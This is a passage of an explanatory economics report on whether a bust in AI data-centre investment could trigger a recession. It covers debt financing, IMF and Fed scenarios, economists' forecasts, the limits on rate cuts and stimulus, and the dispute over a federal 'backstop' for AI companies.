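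But Jefferson also said, as quoted by Treasury Today, that if AI infrastructure came to need much more debt, losses would be larger when sentiment changed. A year later, companies had issued more than $680 billion of AI-related debt in ten months, so his reassurance is weaker now. Some projects are financed with very little equity. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh puts borrowing at about 90% of the value of Meta's Hyperion campus and considers 70% to 80% typical for data-centre buildings.

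The best evidence against a repeat of 2001 is probably that companies use AI data centres far more heavily than carriers used their fibre. By most estimates, less than 5% of American long-distance fibre was carrying traffic after the bust. North American data centres had a vacancy rate of about 1% in mid-2026, and tenants had already leased 92% of the American capacity under construction, according to figures from the property firm JLL that 高 reports.

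It has two weaknesses. New data centres take two to five years to build, so today's vacancy rate reflects decisions made early in the boom, when far less was being built. And a signed lease shows that a tenant has promised to pay, but not that the tenant has customers who will cover the rent, so a full data centre can still earn too little to pay its debts. An opinion article on interest.co.nz makes this point with the example of American railways. They transformed the country, but their investment boom still ended in the Panic of 1873 because lenders wanted their money before the railways could earn it.

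The AI boom's biggest disadvantage compared with the railway and fibre booms is that its chips lose their value sooner. Fibre laid in 1999 was still useful in 2010, when streaming video created demand for it, and Victorian railway lines still carry trains. The first investors lost money, but later owners bought the networks cheaply and the public kept using them. If demand for AI computing arrives ten years late, the chips will be nearly worthless, and only the buildings and their power connections will be worth much.

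Short-lived assets are plainly worse for investors, but their effect on the economy is less clear, and they may even shorten a slump. Carriers had so much spare fibre in 2002 that they had little reason to lay more for years, and equipment makers had to shrink. Spare chips would go out of date much sooner. If companies owned a third more computing capacity than they needed and a fifth of it wore out each year, the surplus would be gone in little more than a year, assuming they bought nothing and demand stayed flat. Growing demand would use it up even faster, although companies whose lenders had lost money might still struggle to pay for new chips.

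No past case has the AI boom's mix of very profitable builders, weaker tenants, short-lived equipment and lending mostly from outside the banks. The internet bust involved similar equipment spending and supplier finance, but the Fed then had plenty of room to cut interest rates, and house prices were about to rise sharply. As of December 2026, traders expect the Fed's next move to be a rate increase.

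## Forecasts of an AI-led recession and the likely policy response

Economists who have modelled an AI bust mostly find that it would slow world growth markedly, and that it could cause an American recession if shares fell a long way. Neither the International Monetary Fund (IMF) nor the Federal Reserve says how likely a bust is. If one came soon, the Fed would have less freedom to cut interest rates than it had in 2001, because high energy prices have raised inflation.

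### What the scenarios assume and find

In October 2025, the IMF published an early scenario in which AI shares fell moderately as part of a general tightening of credit. This would reduce world growth in 2026 by 0.4 percentage points, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026). Growth would drop from 3.1% to about 2.7%, which is weak but not a recession.

In January the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) estimated that American shares were only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom. It warned that a smaller fall could still do a lot of damage, because they were worth 226% of GDP, compared with 132% in 2001. A 29% fall from the 2026 level would destroy wealth equal to 66% of GDP, the same share as a 50% fall from the 2001 level.

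The IMF's October 2026 scenario is harsher. *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes investors losing confidence after AI falls short of its promise or AI companies earn far less than expected. American investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. World growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 points lower, about three times the effect in the earlier scenario. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast.

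Two other IMF scenarios assume that AI succeeds. In one, it raises productivity, global growth is strong and inflation is low. In the other, chipmakers and builders can't keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise and growth slows until the productivity gains arrive.

No committee dates world recessions, but economists usually identify them by a fall in world output per person. The IMF expects world growth of 3.4% in 2027 (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). If 2028 would otherwise be similar, the bust would reduce growth to about 2.1%. That is lower than the roughly 2.5% in 2001, but output per person would still rise by more than 1%.

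The world figure is a poor guide to the United States, which accounts for only about 15% of world output on the IMF's weights. The IMF forecasts American growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to the Associated Press' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If American growth fell by 1.3 percentage points, in line with the world average, the economy would still grow by 1%. If it fell by three points, the economy would shrink by 0.7%, but this would lower world growth by only 0.45 points. Growth in the rest of the world would then have to fall by about one point on average for world growth to fall by 1.3 points.

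The table compares these scenarios with the American estimates discussed earlier. The last row reverses Furman's simulation of what the boom had added to the economy, so it shows roughly what the economy would lose if AI investment returned to its old trend and the share-price gains disappeared.

| Scenario | What goes wrong | Result | Recession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2025 | AI shares fall moderately and credit tightens | World growth 0.4 points lower | No |
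| Gopinath, October 2025 | A dot-com-sized crash costs US households $20 trillion | US growth about 2 points lower | Borderline |
| *The Economist*, 2025 | A similar crash cuts household net worth by 8% | US household spending lower by 1.6% of GDP | Yes, in its judgement |
| IMF, October 2026 | AI disappoints, US investment falls and shares plunge | World growth up to 1.3 points lower | Not for the world, possible for the US |
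| Fed staff, November 2026 | Expected returns and share prices fall | Slowdown and higher unemployment | Depends on the size |
| Furman, reversed | The boom's direct and share-price effects disappear | US GDP 0.6% lower, unemployment 0.3 points higher | No |

Other institutions have described the danger without a comparable estimate of lost output. In December 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Bank of England warned that share prices could fall suddenly if hopes for AI faded. The ECB's private-credit scenario estimates losses at pension funds, insurers and banks, which would be hurt first, but does not show whether the economy would shrink.

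### Why the results differ

Much of the variation between forecasts comes from the size of the crash they assume. Gopinath assumes a far larger crash than the moderate fall in AI shares in the IMF's first scenario, but her estimate still leaves out any fall in investment.

The estimates also depend on assumptions about central banks. In models of the kind the IMF uses, central banks normally cut interest rates when demand falls, which replaces some of the lost spending. The earlier middle case, a loss of 2.6% of GDP, includes no such response. It would be too pessimistic if the Fed were free to cut rates, and about right if inflation kept it from doing so.

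A third difference is which other shocks accompany the fall in share prices. In its 2025 stress test of banks, the Fed assumed that share prices would halve and house prices would fall by a third. In that scenario, GDP dropped by almost 8% and unemployment reached 10%. The Fed designed it to test banks, not to predict an AI bust, but it shows how much worse the modelled effects of a share crash are when house prices collapse too.

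Scenarios also measure losses from different starting points. In its main forecast, the IMF already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate and that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March 2027. If the strait stays closed, a bust would hit a weaker economy than the one in the forecast.

Growth for a full year can also be positive despite a recession, as it was in 2001. Gopinath's two-point loss would lower growth to 0.3% from the IMF's current forecast, and a year with so little growth could easily include two or three quarters of decline.

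Unemployment gives a quicker test. The economist Claudia Sahm found that a recession has usually begun once the three-month average unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its low of the previous year, though this rule gave a false alarm in 2024. Reversing Furman's simulation would raise unemployment too little to trigger the rule, but the 1.3-point rise in the middle case would easily trigger it.

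### The Fed's three scenarios

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, described three scenarios at a conference in San Francisco on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown*). In one, AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the economy stays close to full employment. In another, growth is also above average, but AI displaces workers faster than they can find new jobs, so unemployment rises.

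AI disappoints in the third scenario. After heavy investment and large gains in share prices, investors expect lower returns, valuations fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. The economy later recovers, but without the productivity gains people had hoped for.

Higher unemployment therefore appears in two of the three scenarios for opposite reasons, and the Fed would need to work out which one applies. If demand has fallen, lower interest rates help companies to rehire. If AI has replaced workers such as insurance clerks while the economy is booming, lower rates may create jobs elsewhere, but they won't bring back the lost jobs and could add to inflation.

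Warsh said, "These are illustrative scenarios, not forecasts." He added that the most accurate scenario was probably one the staff hadn't drawn up (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). He gave no figures for the fall in share prices or the rise in unemployment, so the third scenario could describe anything from a weak year to a serious recession.

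### What named economists and officials expect

Krugman is the most confident that a bursting AI bubble would cause a recession, and he bases this on the history of past bubbles. He thinks the slump would be worse than the one after the 1990s technology boom, although he calls its depth highly uncertain. He expects unemployment to stay high for several years even if the recession is short, and he doubts that the government and the Fed would do enough to prevent a painful downturn.

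A large fall in share prices isn't always a burst bubble, so the exceptions since 1950, such as 1987 and 2022, don't directly refute his claim. But this distinction also makes the claim hard to test. If people remember a crash as a burst bubble mainly when a recession follows, the historical link between burst bubbles and recessions will look stronger than it is.

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, told CNN that AI is "already a bubble" and that a downturn will probably begin before the 2028 presidential election (Wilkins, 2026, *Former SEC Chairman Gary Gensler Says AI Is “Already a Bubble”*). He reasons that investors fund new infrastructure before the revenue arrives, as they did with electricity in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s, and eventually pull back. In his view, the only open question is whether the recession will be soft or "something more dramatic".

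History supports Gensler's sequence better than his timing. The United States has had 12 recessions since 1948, so one has begun in about 30% of two-year periods. A recession before the election would fit his forecast even if a war or an energy shortage caused it.

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, worries about how much growth depends on one industry. In November she described the world economy as "standing on one leg, on the AI leg". The data partly support her. The IMF counts 32 countries that produce 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April, and South Korea's exports were more than 80% higher in September than a year earlier. She thinks people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. Investors may therefore give up on AI before it has had time to raise productivity.

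Marieke Blom, chief economist at ING, estimated in GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* that AI capital expenditure accounted for about a third of American growth. She said technology was the only sector where investment was growing. Furman's lower estimate, which subtracts imports, suggests that the American economy depends less on AI than Blom's figure implies, though its suppliers in Asia depend on it more.

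Some economists expect a fall in AI share prices without claiming that investors are irrational. *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how, in August, ECB staff compared two explanations of the boom. Investors may be overconfident, or they may be paying a fair price for a small chance of enormous profits. For example, if a company has a 10% chance of being worth $1,000 a share and a 90% chance of being worth $50, a fair price is $145, but there is a 90% chance that the price will later fall by about two-thirds. The ECB economists concluded that both explanations point to a correction at some stage, and that overconfidence would make it sharper.

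Others doubt that there is a bubble. In October 2025 Peter Oppenheimer, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, argued that profits rather than speculation had driven most of the rise in technology shares, and that the leading companies had unusually strong finances. He added that investors were not in a bubble "yet". A year later Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at Moody's Ratings, noted that the large hyperscalers had entered the boom with plenty of cash. That is a good reason to expect them to repay their lenders, but they could still stop buying chips.

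In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, thought the AI boom might end in a bust like the dot-com one but was unlikely to cause a financial crisis, because companies weren't financing it with debt. He expected that in a bust shareholders would lose money but banks would be fine. His reasoning was sound, but like Jefferson's, it predates the heavy borrowing of 2026.

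Furman's work is now the better argument for a mild outcome because it relies on two facts that don't depend on how companies raise money. Much of the equipment is imported, and household spending responds weakly to share prices. The argument would look much too optimistic if households cut spending by 3 cents, rather than 1, for each dollar they lost.

### Why 87% is not a probability

In the Fed's September and October survey, 87% of market contacts (20 of 23 people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms) named AI as a risk, up from 50% in May. A broad fall in the prices of risky assets came second, at 52%, Lichtenberg reports.

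The Fed asked survey respondents which risks worried them, not how likely they thought those risks were. The result would be 87% whether the 20 respondents who cited an AI bust all put its chance at 10% or at 60%.

The sample is also small and not random, because the Fed chose people whose work gives them a close view of markets. Respondents named risks to the financial system, which can suffer without a recession, as it did when share prices crashed in 1987. The rise since May is more informative, because it suggests that people who trade and lend for a living had become more worried about AI even before the autumn fall in share prices.

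In January, 52% of chief economists polled by the World Economic Forum expected American AI shares to fall over the next year, while 40% expected further gains, according to TRENDS MENA. Nearly three-quarters thought a sharp fall would spread to the rest of the economy. The 52% figure is the share of economists who expected a fall, not the probability of one, since some of them may have been nearly certain and others almost undecided.

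### Rate cuts

When the Fed lowers its main interest rate, banks pay less to borrow overnight and usually charge less for loans. A family borrowing $400,000 over 30 years pays about $2,660 a month at 7% and $2,400 at 6%. Lower rates also tend to support share prices and weaken the dollar, which helps exporters.

Cheaper credit would do little for the AI companies themselves. If the cost of capital fell from 10% to 9%, $100 billion of chips with a five-year life would have to earn $25.7 billion a year to break even, instead of $26.4 billion. That difference won't save an owner that has lost its customers. Cheaper credit would help the economy mostly through other industries, above all housing.

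Economists disagree about how much rate cuts raise GDP, but a common rule of thumb is that a one-point cut raises it by 0.5% to 1% after a year or two. To make up the 2.6% loss in the middle case, the Fed would need to cut by 2.6 to 5.2 points. Its main rate was about 3.5% in late August, judging by a report in Fortune (2026) that most traders expected a quarter-point rise to 3.75% in September. The Fed cut by 4.75 points in 2001 alone, but now its rate might reach zero before it had cut enough. It would then have to buy bonds to lower long-term rates. Warsh has long criticised the Fed for holding too many bonds, so he may be slower to buy them than his predecessors were.

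Inflation may stop the Fed from cutting even that much. In January the IMF said that an AI bust would call for rapid interest rate cuts. But war broke out in the Middle East at the end of February, and oil has since traded above $100 a barrel. Major central banks have been raising rates in response, according to the ECB, and investors expect further increases.

Under a rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993, a central bank sets its interest rate 1.5 points higher for each point of inflation above target, and half a point lower for each 1% by which output falls short of what the economy can produce. An AI bust that reduced output by 2.6% would justify a cut of 1.3 points, but inflation one point above target would justify an increase of 1.5 points, which would more than cancel the cut.

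The conflict would probably ease as the bust went on. Weaker demand lowers inflation, and people use less oil when they build and travel less. The Fed could cut rates early if it expected this, but that would be risky. Warsh said in August that inflation had to be moving clearly towards the target and added, "Otherwise, we have work to do," according to Semafor's *Warsh's hawkish turn meets its skeptics*. So soon after saying this, he would find it awkward to cut rates in response to a fall in technology shares.

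Politics complicates the Fed's response. President Trump has demanded lower rates, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this added to investors' doubts about whether Warsh would fight inflation. If investors thought Warsh was cutting rates to please the president, they might demand higher interest on long-term bonds, which would make mortgages more expensive. Long-term rates don't always follow the Fed anyway. It cut its main rate by one percentage point between September and December 2024, and the ten-year Treasury yield rose by roughly a point over about the same period.

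### Emergency lending

A rate cut makes borrowing cheaper, but in a panic lenders may refuse to lend at any interest rate. The Fed can then lend directly. Banks can borrow from it at any time against good collateral, and in "unusual and exigent circumstances" it can also lend to other firms. Since 2010 the law has barred it from using this emergency power to rescue a single failing company. An emergency programme must be open to a broad group and have the Treasury secretary's approval.

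In March 2020 the Fed promised to buy corporate bonds, and in April it set a combined limit of $750 billion on its two purchase programmes. Investors started buying bonds again soon after the first announcement, and the Fed bought only about $14 billion in the market. It also accepted bonds from some companies that had just lost their investment grade, including Ford. A similar programme could help Oracle if it fell to junk during an AI panic and the usual buyers couldn't absorb its bonds.

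Such lending works when the borrower is sound but short of cash. Suppose a data-centre owner has to repay $2 billion next month and no lender will refinance the debt. If the building's future rent is worth $2.5 billion, an emergency loan keeps the owner in business and the Fed gets its money back. If the rent is worth only $1.2 billion because the tenant is failing, the emergency loan delays the default and moves some of the loss to the public.

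In a crisis it can be hard to tell which kind of borrower is asking for help, especially when so many leases and guarantees are off balance sheets. The IMF also warns that repeated rescues may encourage investors to take more risk because they expect to be rescued again. Private-credit funds would be a hard case for the Fed. Lending to them could protect ordinary borrowers like the dental chain in Ohio, but it would also protect the funds' investors from losses on data-centre loans that paid very high interest because they were risky.

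### Government spending and public debt

Some government support starts automatically. When people lose their jobs, they pay less tax and many receive unemployment benefits, so their spending falls by less than their wages. Congress can also send households money, cut taxes or pay for public works. Payments to people who have lost their jobs usually raise spending more than tax cuts for rich shareholders do, because shareholders can save the money.

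In a $33.6 trillion economy, a stimulus package worth 1% of GDP would cost $336 billion. If each dollar added a dollar to output, the package would offset more than a third of the 2.6% loss in the middle case. Interest on the extra debt at 5% would cost about $17 billion a year, which the government could afford.

The government's existing debt is a bigger obstacle. Federal debt held by investors was about a third of GDP in 2001 and is now about as large as GDP. If a new stimulus package made investors nervous and yields rose by one percentage point, the government would eventually pay about $336 billion more in interest each year as it replaced old bonds, as much as the package itself. Yields could fall instead. In many past slumps, nervous investors bought government bonds and pushed yields down, as they did on the worst days of the autumn fall in AI shares.

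A bust would also reduce tax revenue. The federal government collects a lot of tax from people who sell shares at a profit and from employees who receive shares as pay. Its revenue fell from 20% of GDP in 2000 to about 16% in 2004, partly because of tax cuts and partly because those gains had disappeared. The deficit was already around 6% of GDP in 2025, whereas the government had a surplus in 2000.

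Other countries would have similar trouble. The IMF said in January that many governments had less room to borrow than before, and the BIS's *Progress and peril* lists rebuilding that room among its priorities after the energy shock. South Korea and Taiwan would need support most, since they would bear a large share of the lost chip orders.

### The dispute over a federal "backstop"

Serious debate about public support for AI companies began on 5 November 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private investors and perhaps governments would help finance its data centres. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would lower the company's borrowing costs and let it borrow more against the same chips.

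If a government guarantee lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt from 9% to 6%, the borrower would save $3 billion a year. But lenders charge the extra three points mainly because they might lose money. The guarantee moves that risk to taxpayers, who receive nothing for it unless the government charges a fee.

The reaction was hostile. Friar wrote the same day that the word had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI wasn't seeking a guarantee for its commitments. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, though he acknowledged having discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. A week before Friar's remarks, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to data centres and AI servers. Altman said that supporting a whole industry, which he favoured, was different from giving his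 own company a guarantee.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied to Friar that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the United States had at least five leading developers, so others would take the place of one that failed. This argument, like Nvidia's claim that another tenant could take over the Ohio site, fails if demand for AI is too low to support any of the developers.

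Later that month Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. He was arguing against policies that might slow the boom, but critics saw the beginnings of a case for a rescue, since it is harder for a government to let an industry fail when growth depends on it.

Nvidia has since given OpenAI much of what Friar described. Under the Ohio guarantee, Nvidia's shareholders, not taxpayers, carry the risk. They also benefit from the chip sales, which makes the arrangement fairer than a public guarantee.

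The government already supports the boom in less visible ways. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. A profitable company that buys $100 billion of chips can cut that year's federal tax bill by up to $21 billion, though it would otherwise have saved most of that over the following years. Many states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In February 2026 the administration chose a $33 billion gas power plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, as one of the first projects under Japan's promise to invest $550 billion in the United States. SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in the same part of the state, is to run the plant.

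None of this obliges the government to cover losses in a bust. But it could rescue a company without calling it a bailout, by signing large contracts for computing or by buying shares, as it did in August 2025 when it took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. Supporters would say the country must avoid losing AI capacity to China, but keeping the data centres running doesn't require rescuing the people who paid for them. WorldCom's network kept working throughout its bankruptcy, while its shareholders lost everything and its bondholders took large losses.

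Public opinion would make an open rescue difficult, since candidates who wanted to slow data-centre construction did well in the November 2026 elections. But politicians don't always keep their promises in a crisis. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, and the S&P 500 fell by almost 9%. Congress passed a revised version four days later because lawmakers feared that bank failures would cut off credit to everyone. The failure of an AI developer couldn't do that on its own, but failures among the insurers and funds that had lent to its landlords might.
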